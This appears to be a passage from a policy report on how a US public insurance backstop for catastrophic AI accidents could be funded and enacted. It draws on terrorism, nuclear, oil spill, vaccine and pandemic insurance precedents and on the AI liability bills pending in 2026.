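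### Why blameless policyholders pay

According to the Federal Insurance Office, the surcharge applies to every policy in the kinds of insurance that TRIA covers, even if the customer turned down terrorism cover. A bakery in Nebraska that declined the cover could help pay for losses from an attack on an office tower in New York.

There are several reasons to spread the cost of terrorism reinsurance across businesses with commercial insurance. Terrorists can't be made to pay, and charging only the insurers that had claimed would take back the reinsurance just when they needed it. GAO estimated that charging only the buyers of terrorism cover, in advance, would raise the price of that cover by 16 to 43 percent and lead 10 to 27 percent of them to drop it. Every business with commercial insurance also gains something if banks keep lending and builders keep building after an attack.

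These reasons are weaker for AI, because an identifiable industry earns money from the models that create the risk. If Congress copied TRIA, the Nebraska bakery would help repay the cost of an AI accident even if it had never used AI. A surcharge on developers would be fairer, but the surviving developers might owe it while customers and investors were leaving, as could also happen with a nuclear-style retrospective premium. Companies founded after the accident would also owe the surcharge, while the company that caused it would not. Surcharges on AI customers would spread the cost further, but many of the victims would have to pay them.

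### Nine cents a barrel

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund shows how a levy collected in advance works. The fund pays for cleaning up spills and for some of the damage, then tries to recover the money from the company responsible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), a company that has paid more than its legal liability limit can also claim the excess from the fund. The fund therefore covers costs above a liability cap, as an AI backstop might.

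A tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products has supplied most of the money. The rate began at 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and reached 9 cents in 2017. The fund's balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in September 2024. It earned $362 million in interest that year, more than it had recently been spending.

Congress has repeatedly let the oil spill tax expire, for about 11 years after 1994, for two months in early 2018 and for all of 2019. It expired again at the end of 2025, and the IRS set the 2026 tax on crude oil without it. *Oil Tax for Federal Spill Fund Lapsed with New Year*, from PEER, a group that represents public employees on environmental matters, put the yield at about half a billion dollars a year. Refiners usually pass the tax on to their customers and cannot bill them again later, so tax experts quoted in Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to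 expire* thought Congress was unlikely to recover the lost revenue by applying the tax retroactively.

Lawmakers may let the levy that finances a fund lapse if the fund has built up a large balance and has not yet had to cover a disaster. But the oil spill fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill. The Deepwater Horizon spill cost about 45 times as much, though BP could afford to pay.

The tax also misses some companies the fund protects. In 2011 the IRS decided that crude made from oil sands was exempt, although the fund pays to clean it up. Cargo shipping companies don't pay the tax either. An AI fund would have the same problem if it paid for harm from models whose developers didn't have to pay into it.

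### Seventy-five cents a dose

The American vaccine injury programme matches the charge to the risk more closely. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25. The tax goes into a trust fund that covers medical expenses, lost wages and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, according to HRSA (2025), the health agency that runs the programme. The fund held about $4.6 billion in September 2024 (*Vaccine Injury Trust Fund*, 2024).

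The programme can pay claims only from this fund, according to a summary of the law by PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. If the money ran out, later claimants would have to wait. That is tolerable when injuries arrive a few at a time, but after a $100 billion accident most victims would go unpaid. The programme also covers a vaccine only after Congress has taxed it and the health secretary has added it to a list. A House bill from July 2026 would raise the tax to $2.20 and allow the programme to add COVID-19 vaccines, more than five years after Americans began receiving them. An AI levy that listed particular kinds of model would go out of date faster.

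Both funds hold their savings as government securities. When a fund needs cash, the Treasury has to raise it by taxing or borrowing, as it would if the fund did not exist. The levy eases that burden only if the government borrows less while the fund is growing. It more reliably shifts some of the cost to oil companies and their customers, who will have contributed billions of dollars before a spill.

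Congress could instead require developers to set aside the money themselves. GAO examined this idea for terrorism insurers and found that accounting standards did not let them reserve money for an attack that had not happened, and that tax law did not let them deduct it. A struggling AI developer would also want to spend its reserve, and its creditors might claim it. A trust could protect the money, but each developer's savings would cover only its own accidents, and few could save enough.

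### What to charge for

A vaccine dose is a good unit to tax because each one carries a small chance of injury, but AI has no equally good unit. The table divides a levy of $1 billion among three hypothetical developers. Developer A has many customers. Developer B has trained equally large models but sells less. Developer C trains smaller models and lets anyone download them for free.

| Basis of the levy | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
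|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | $400 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| Computing power used to run models | $700 million | $250 million | $50 million |
| Revenue | $800 million | $200 million | nothing |

A government could charge developers for the computing power they use in training, which is a rough measure of what a model can do. The charge would reach Developer C and apply before anyone could misuse the model. But it would favour Developer A, which can spread the cost over many more customers than Developer B. A developer could reduce its bill by training a small model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or by making more of its improvements after the main training run.

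Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. If that need halved every year, after three years a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing power, and would pay an eighth as much under a fee on raw computing power. Trout would therefore charge for "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by an official estimate of algorithmic progress.

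If the agency estimated that efficiency doubled each year when it really tripled, its multiplier after three years would be 8 instead of 27, and developers would pay less than a third of the intended fee. Developers keep their best methods secret, so the agency would probably learn of improvements late. A single multiplier for the whole industry would also undercharge the company with the best secret methods.

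**Running models.** A levy on the computing power that runs models would grow with use, which is closer to a charge per dose. The government could collect it from cloud companies, as it collects the oil tax from refiners and importers. But Developer C would owe little because other people run its models, sometimes on their own machines. The levy would favour small, efficient models, which is sensible only if they are also safer. It could be higher on a million homework questions than on one agent attacking a power grid. It would also make safety monitoring more expensive, since developers use one model to monitor another and would pay the levy on both.

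**Revenue.** Auditors already check companies' revenue, and companies with more revenue can usually pay more. But a revenue levy would favour developers that give their products away to win customers, or that use their best models only inside their own business. A large technology company could include AI in the price of its office software and report little AI revenue. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a developer selling harmless translation software could owe more than one releasing a model that helps people make weapons.

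The agency could charge each developer according to an estimate of the harm that developer was likely to cause. This is the only basis that would give developers a reason to take precautions, but they would dispute the estimates. Companies that are good at persuading inspectors would pay less, and those that inspectors cannot reach would pay nothing. Income would also be unsteady, because a single new test could halve or double an estimate.

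A levy based on both revenue and assessed risk would work better than one based on either alone. Congress could set the total and divide it among developers by revenue, with a multiplier for risk. Suppose the levy must raise $1 billion from two developers with revenue of $60 billion and $40 billion. Based on revenue alone, they would owe $600 million and $400 million. If inspectors judged the smaller developer twice as risky for its size, its revenue would count double, and the two would owe $429 million and $571 million. Errors in the risk estimates would change each developer's share but not the total raised.

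No combination of taxes would reach everyone. The oil tax covers imports, and an AI levy could also apply to what American customers pay foreign developers. But there is no sale to tax when a company downloads a foreign model and runs it on its own computers. A tax on AI chips would reach that company, but it would also reach laboratories that use the same chips to forecast the weather. If the levy misses such models, the developers who pay it will subsidise cover for harm caused by those who don't. Congress could pay for that share from general taxation, because the victims are not to blame for the gap in the levy.

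### How long $50 billion would take

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's rate at about $50 billion a year in late November. The figures are not quite comparable because, according to Axios, Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. A 1 percent levy on their combined $118 billion would raise about $1.18 billion a year.

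At that rate, the fund would reach $50 billion after about 42 years, or about 25 years if it earned 4 percent interest. The table, which leaves out interest, shows that this time depends heavily on growth.

| Yearly growth in the two companies' revenue | Years to reach $50 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| 10 percent | 17 |
| 20 percent | 12 |
| 50 percent | 8 |

Google's parent, Alphabet, would change the result more than either of them. Its revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, and including all of it would cut the time, assuming no growth, to less than ten years. But Alphabet would then supply more than three-quarters of the money, mostly because it sells advertising. Google's AI revenue would be a fairer base if the government could separate it from the rest.

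In the example, the promise costs about 0.7 percent of the two companies' revenue on average, which is less than the 1 percent levy. But with a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, there is about a one-in-three chance that one would happen before the fund was full, assuming no growth or interest.

If the disaster came at the end of the second year and the public layer owed $50 billion, the fund would hold $2.4 billion and the Treasury would have to borrow the other $47.6 billion. The table shows the surcharge needed to recover the borrowed money, before interest, from either the two developers or the commercial insurance customers who would repay a terrorism loss.

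| Who pays the surcharge | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 10 years, collecting 140 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two developers, on revenue of $118 billion | 8.1 percent | 4.0 percent | 5.7 percent |
| Insurance customers, on premiums of $327 billion | 2.9 percent | 1.5 percent | 2.0 percent |

The developers' rates hold only if both companies survive with their revenue intact. If revenue halved after the disaster, the rates would double. If one company had caused the accident and failed, the other would face the whole bill. For a company with $50 billion of revenue, that would be 9.5 percent of revenue a year for ten years. Few investors would finance a company with that obligation, and it might leave the business or the country.

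Repayment would be easier over a longer period. A 3 percent surcharge on the two companies' revenue would repay the $47.6 billion, with 4 percent interest, in about 20 years. If the public layer had paid the full $80 billion, the same surcharge would take more than 50 years, and most of each early payment would cover interest. If a loss is large enough, the industry cannot realistically repay all of it, and Congress would do better to decide beforehand how much it will forgive.

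Australia's terrorism pool relies on its accumulated assets, A$2 billion of private reinsurance above a A$500 million deductible, and a A$10 billion government guarantee (Jain 2026, *ARPC completes reduced $2bn terrorism retrocession program for 2026*). An AI fund could begin with a larger guarantee and reduce it as the levy built up savings. The law should let the Treasury lend to the fund automatically, because a fund that had to ask Congress for money in its second year would be of little use. It should also set the rate and length of any later surcharge in advance, so that developers and their lenders could plan for it.

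## When governments enact backstops

An AI levy, a public guarantee and authority for the Treasury to lend would all need an act of Congress. Congress created the nuclear scheme in 1957, before any serious American reactor accident, and the terrorism scheme in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. It never voted on a pandemic scheme proposed in 2020, and officials have studied a cyber scheme for years. The two schemes that passed had the backing of industries that threatened to stop building or lending without them. AI developers have made no such threat, and none of the AI bills circulating in December 2026 appears to include a public insurance layer.

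### A bargain before any accident

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Manufacturers and utilities soon objected that a reactor accident could bankrupt them, since insurers would cover only $60 million. The Supreme Court, reviewing the Price-Anderson Act in 1978, recounted that company spokesmen had told Congress they would leave the field unless it limited their liability. In March 1957 a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated reactors, estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Congress passed the act less than six months later.

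The companies' threat worked because the government wanted reactors quickly. Britain had opened a nuclear power station in 1956, and American officials did not want to fall behind. The industry got generous terms, with liability capped at $560 million, or 8 percent of the property damage in the Brookhaven estimate.

In 1956 the Commission approved a reactor near Detroit despite its own safety advisers' doubts, and did not publish their report. In return for the indemnity, Congress used the 1957 Act to give the advisers permanent legal status, make their reviews public and require a hearing on each reactor licence. It could insist on this because the companies needed the indemnity before they could build. Congress would have less to bargain with once AI developers had trained and released their models, unless it could also stop them from training the next ones.

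### Fourteen months after September 11

The House of Representatives passed a terrorism insurance bill 11 weeks after the September 11 attacks. The bill would have made insurers and their customers repay the federal money and limited lawsuits by victims. Senate Democrats opposed the limits on lawsuits, and the two chambers did not agree on a text until November 2002. Most of the delay therefore came from a fight over liability, which would probably be just as hard to settle for AI.

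Meanwhile, property owners, builders and banks kept pressing for a backstop. In 2002 the Real Estate Roundtable, a lobbying group that wanted one, reported that a shortage of terrorism cover had stalled or cancelled $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states. Its survey could not separate the effect of missing insurance from that of a weak economy, but it gave members of Congress examples of stalled buildings in their own states.

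The resulting law, TRIA, originally had much easier terms for insurers than it does today. In 2003 an insurer's deductible was 7 percent of its premium, and the Treasury paid 90 percent of losses above that. The table applies three sets of terms to an insurer with $2 billion of relevant premium and a loss of $1.4 billion. The pandemic terms come from the bill that failed in 2020.

| Terms | Deductible | Federal share above it | Insurer pays | Government pays |
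|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, 2003 | 7 percent | 90 percent | $266 million | $1.13 billion |
| Terrorism, 2026 | 20 percent | 80 percent | $600 million | $800 million |
| Pandemic bill, 2020 | 5 percent | 95 percent | $165 million | $1.24 billion |

### Pandemics and cyberattacks

In May 2020, Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, which copied TRIA's structure. Insurers that chose to join would have to offer business interruption cover for future public health emergencies. The government would share losses once they passed $250 million across the industry, up to $750 billion a year. The bill did not cover losses from COVID-19.

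Insurers opposed it even though the government would have carried most of the loss. Their trade association, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, estimated that small businesses alone were losing between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. The country's home, motor and business insurers held about $800 billion of capital in total, enough to cover those losses for two or three months. Insurers argued that no insurer could spread a loss that hit every customer at once. They proposed instead that businesses buy cover from the government, which would pay up to 80 percent of their payroll and expenses for three months. Insurers would only help sell the cover.

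Congress had also removed much of the pressure for a backstop by lending businesses about $800 billion and forgiving most of it. Insurers had not visibly withdrawn cover either. The Insurance Services Office, which also drafted the 2025 AI exclusions, had written a standard virus exclusion in 2006, after the SARS outbreak. State regulators approved it, and insurers used it for 14 years without much protest because no bank refused a loan for lack of pandemic cover. When businesses sued for their losses in 2020, most courts ruled for the insurers. AI cover in late 2026 looks more like pandemic cover before 2020 than like terrorism cover in early 2002, because insurers have gained the right to exclude the risk before many customers have had a claim.

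The history of cyber insurance shows that asking for a study first may not lead to a backstop. When Congress renewed TRIA in 2019, it asked GAO to examine cyberterrorism. In 2022, GAO recommended that the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency assess whether the government should insure catastrophic cyberattacks. The Treasury asked for public comments that autumn, and the White House promised an assessment in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy. Seven years after Congress asked for the study, there is no programme. Insurers still sell cyber cover, so few of their customers have a reason to demand a backstop.

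### What the successful proposals shared

The table compares the four cases. The limit on losses includes the small share that insurers would have paid, except in the nuclear case, where the limit is the federal indemnity alone.

| Proposal | Who pressed for it | Had cover disappeared? | Limit on losses | Limit as a share of GDP that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1957 | Manufacturers, utilities and insurers | Never available in full | $500 million per accident | 0.1 percent |
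| Terrorism, 2002 | Insurers, property owners and banks | Yes, within months | $100 billion a year | 0.9 percent |
| Pandemic, 2020 | Retailers, brokers and other buyers, against insurers | Yes, but 14 years earlier | $750 billion a year | 3.5 percent |
| Cyber, since 2019 | Some insurers and researchers | No | None set | None set |

An organised industry that needs cover seems to matter most. Both successful proposals had one, and its member groups could show what would stop without a law. A recent withdrawal of cover helps them make that case. A limited cost probably helps too. The $80 billion gap in the AI example would be about a quarter of 1 percent of American GDP, well within the range that Congress has accepted. But an AI disaster with a $1 trillion gap would cost nearly as large a share of GDP as the pandemic bill allowed.

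Both successful laws also had expiry dates, which let doubtful members vote for something that looked temporary. This is the weakest of the four conditions, because lobbyists and members could expect renewals. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of these conditions. The pandemic bill, for example, combined an expensive promise, a divided industry and an alternative source of money.

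### Whether terms written after a disaster are worse

Supporters of early action often argue that a law written in a panic will be too generous to industry, and TRIA's history partly supports them. Insurers paid nothing for the federal cover, and in its first year the insurer in the example would have borne less than half the loss it would bear now. But Congress raised deductibles and lowered the federal share when it renewed the law. And the bill that the House passed within 11 weeks, when the panic was greatest, would have required more repayment than the law enacted a year later.

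Price-Anderson also counts against the claim, because Congress wrote it calmly, before any accident, and still gave the industry a low cap and nearly free cover. Congress toughened the law in 1988, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, by raising the most each reactor owner could owe for another's accident from $5 million to $63 million.

Congress also acted after large losses in two other cases. It created an oil spill fund in 1986 but began taxing oil companies to fill it only after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. After the urban riots of 1967, it offered insurers reinsurance against riot losses if they paid a premium and joined state plans that insured buildings in inner cities. It let the programme end in the 1980s.

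Blame therefore seems to matter more than timing. Congress helped insurers, airlines and property owners after September 11, when the public saw them as victims, but taxed the oil industry after the Alaskan spill, which the public blamed on an oil company. An AI company whose model had killed thousands of people would be in a position like the oil company's, and would probably get harsher terms than it could negotiate today. If terrorists had misused the model, the industry might present itself as a fellow victim.

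Timing matters more for two other reasons. A fee can persuade a developer to take precautions against an accident only if it is collected beforehand. And if victims have no scheme to claim from, Congress must design one while they wait. The terrorism law took 14 months to enact, and it covered only future attacks.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks takes the same view, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had formed in late September, warned developers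 to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

Existing law may not support that policy. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show for an AI agent acting on its own. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and leave nobody liable. Eastland adds that courts have few precedents for dividing responsibility between a model's developer and the business using it.

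At a White House meeting in November, task force officials changed their tone and advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious incidents, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The officials thought agencies' earlier standards for punishing cyber incidents discouraged companies from sharing information.

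The advice concerned action by regulators, so it would not stop an injured hospital or bank from suing. More reports would help in designing a backstop, because insurers and the government would have better data on how models fail. But a company that expects no penalty for an incident has less reason to prevent the next one, and a year of lenience may not be long enough to build a useful record.

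### The bills before Congress

Most of the bills concern safety tests, or who can sue whom. The table sets out the main ones.

| Proposal | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, then FRONTIER Act | Draft in June 2026, bill in July, since revised | Safety plans, outside audits and a federal regulator |
| Senate talks led by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Stalled by late September | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models |
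| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October | Developers liable for harm by their agents |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers, October | Tests, outside evaluators, limited power to block models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December | Government evaluators inside companies, developer liability |
| MONITOR Act | Released around the start of December | Approval before a model's release |

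Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first of these in June. The 269-page draft has four parts, on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). None of them deals with insurance. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups opposed the draft's proposed three-year override of state laws on developing AI models. Seven weeks after releasing the draft, the two members introduced its part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since revised the act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

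The Senate talks followed a similar course. The proposed bill would have required developers to design their most capable models with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would have let companies challenge blocked releases in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

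Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) comes closest to the subject of backstops. It would make developers liable for harm their agents cause to outsiders, even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Republican Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill with a lower standard, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and their customers liable for reckless use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At the hearing where Hawley promoted his bill, law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability, while most of the Republican senators stressed competition with China.

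Neither bill would give the developer more money. Suppose the developer in the $100 billion accident has $20 billion, and strict liability would raise victims' chance of winning in court from 50 to 90 percent. Their expected recovery would rise from $10 billion to $18 billion, but the developer still couldn't pay the other $80 billion in losses. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would go a little further by making all the frontier developers in a model's chain of development jointly liable and holding a developer that publishes a model's weights responsible for five years. This would make more companies liable, but only those that had helped to make the model.

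Ghaffary reports that Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. Critics have mostly attacked the bill's limits on the government's power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

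The newest proposals are the strictest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

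None of these proposals includes a public insurance layer, according to descriptions by sponsors, lawyers and reporters. Campaigners have not asked for one either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to the Senate to demand binding safety standards, independent audits and protection for state laws, but their letter did not mention compensation.

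Two of the bills could still make a backstop easier to create. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Congress could make proof of insurance a condition of approval, as the nuclear regulator does for reactors. The strict liability bill would help less directly, by increasing the damages developers might have to pay. If it passed, they might ask Congress to limit their liability, as the nuclear industry did in the 1950s. Congress could then demand a levy and inspections in return.

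### Adding AI to the terrorism law

Bills still pending when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next likely opportunity to enact an AI backstop is the renewal of TRIA, which expires on 31 December 2027. Hemenway reports that insurers have already begun to lobby for renewal. Property owners and banks want it too, so Congress will probably pass something. The Treasury already has staff and rules for paying insurers after a disaster.

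Past renewals suggest that an AI amendment would struggle, because Congress has been less willing to add new kinds of loss than to change what counts as terrorism. In 2007 the House voted to extend the programme to group life insurance and to require insurers to offer cover for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks. The Senate left both out, and the House accepted the Senate's version days before the law was due to expire. The final text dropped the requirement that attackers be acting for foreigners, which widened the programme at little extra cost.

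Other provisions have also delayed the law. In December 2014 a senator blocked the renewal over a section on licensing insurance agents, and the programme lapsed for 12 days. Terrorism insurers and their customers might therefore resist any addition that could delay their own cover. An AI scheme would need new definitions, a deductible based on AI business and a way to pay people without policies, and each could be disputed.

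The politics would also differ from those of the AI bills, since the banking committees handle TRIA and most of the AI bills fall to the commerce committees. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has questioned the administration about a hidden backstop for AI companies, would then be in line to chair the Senate's banking committee. She would probably reject free cover for AI developers but might accept a scheme that made them pay.

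A smaller amendment, such as adding an AI disaster to the Treasury's yearly exercise for terrorism insurers, would have a better chance of passing. But it may lead to little further action, as the 2019 request for a cyber study did. Congress could reduce that risk by also setting a deadline for the Treasury to send it a draft law.

### Paying premiums in China

China has used public money to encourage insurance for new technology rather than waiting for insurers to withdraw. A programme begun in 2015 pays up to 80 percent of the premium when manufacturers insure newly developed industrial equipment. For a machine insured for 100 million yuan at a rate of 3 percent, the state would pay up to 2.4 million of the 3 million yuan premium. In March 2026, China issued guidelines on state-supported technology insurance.

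When a state subsidises premiums instead of promising to pay for a catastrophe, its cost is small and known in advance, and the insurer still bears the loss. If an AI developer's $300 million policy had an annual premium of 10 percent and the United States paid 80 percent of that premium, the subsidy would cost $24 million a year. After a $100 billion accident, the policy would add at most $300 million to what victims received. The subsidy would also shield the developer from most of the price of the risk.

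China's policy may still influence Congress, because American officials worry about competing with China. In the 1950s, a similar worry about Britain and the Soviet Union helped the nuclear industry get its liability cap. Supporters of an AI backstop could make the same argument, though competition is a better reason to insure the customers of a new technology than to protect developers from liability for the harm they cause.

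### Who would gain and who would lose

The effect of a backstop depends on what the government would have done without it. Suppose the accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and that, without a scheme, Congress would pay half of the missing $80 billion afterward. The table shows each group's average yearly cost, in millions of dollars, if the scheme does not change the chance of an accident.

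| | No scheme | Free backstop | Backstop with a full levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxpayers | 400 | 800 | 0 |
| Developers, beyond their own $20 billion | 0 | 0 | 800 |

Victims gain from a backstop whether it is free to developers or paid for by a levy on them, but they gain less than the $80 billion figure suggests if Congress would have helped them anyway. Taxpayers lose if the backstop is free and gain if there is a levy. Developers benefit from a free backstop because it reassures their customers and lenders at no cost, whereas a levy makes them pay for a risk they can now leave to others.

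Developers would therefore lobby against the levy, but they would disagree with one another. A developer that could pay the whole $100 billion would gain little from public cover, and under a flat levy it would help pay for the risk that weaker rivals create. A start-up would gain more, because hospitals and banks might hesitate to rely on a company that could not pay for its mistakes.

Insurers would welcome reinsurance that limited their losses, but might oppose a requirement to sell AI cover. In 2020 they rejected a voluntary scheme that would have paid 95 percent of their losses above a small deductible. They have already removed much of their own exposure by excluding AI from their policies. Businesses that use AI have more to gain, because they may now be uninsured for losses that they assume their policies cover. If developers passed on the levy, these businesses would pay for some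 of the protection through higher prices.

### Acting now, in stages or later

The case for waiting is that Congress has little evidence to go on. The AI exclusions are less than a year old, and few policyholders have had a claim refused. Insurers may build a market for AI risks, as they did for cyber risks, and programs that Congress creates tend to stay. A law written around today's half-dozen frontier developers might fit the industry poorly in ten years.

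But waiting would change the public layer very little. If private AI policies offered billions of dollars in coverage by 2030, as Trout and colleagues think possible, and the developer in the example bought one covering $5 billion, the gap would fall only from $80 billion to $75 billion.

Delay has two costs. With a 1 percent chance of the accident each year, there is nearly a 5 percent chance of one in five years, and compensation for its victims would depend on what Congress then decided. A backstop would only shift that loss from the victims to someone else. Delay also makes society as a whole worse off. A fee that tracked risk would persuade the developer to buy the $150 million precaution, which saves society an average of $500 million a year, so each year without the fee wastes an average of $350 million.

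A free backstop would bring none of that second benefit, and it could do harm if it encouraged developers to build more dangerous models. If the backstop raised the yearly chance of the accident from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, the extra harm would average $100 million a year. Faster and more certain payment might be worth that, because a hospital that received money within weeks could reopen sooner. But the fee and the safety conditions are much more urgent than the public money.

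A staged law could follow that order. Congress could begin with compulsory private cover, a levy, and duties to report incidents and keep records, all of which it could easily change later, and then add the public guarantee. Allen's CSIS plan would instead begin with gathering data and make the later stages depend on new decisions by Congress. The cyber programme never got past gathering data.

Congress could avoid the same delay by fixing the start date of the guarantee in the first law. If it passed the law in December 2027, developers could begin paying the levy in 2028, and the guarantee could take effect in January 2030 unless Congress repealed it. The two years before then would give the Treasury time to write claims rules and developers time to arrange private cover. The law would also need an interim rule for accidents before 2030. It could let the Treasury advance victims a limited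 sum, such as $10 billion, and recover it from the levy. That would cover an eighth of the gap in the example and pay for the most urgent needs while Congress decided on the rest.
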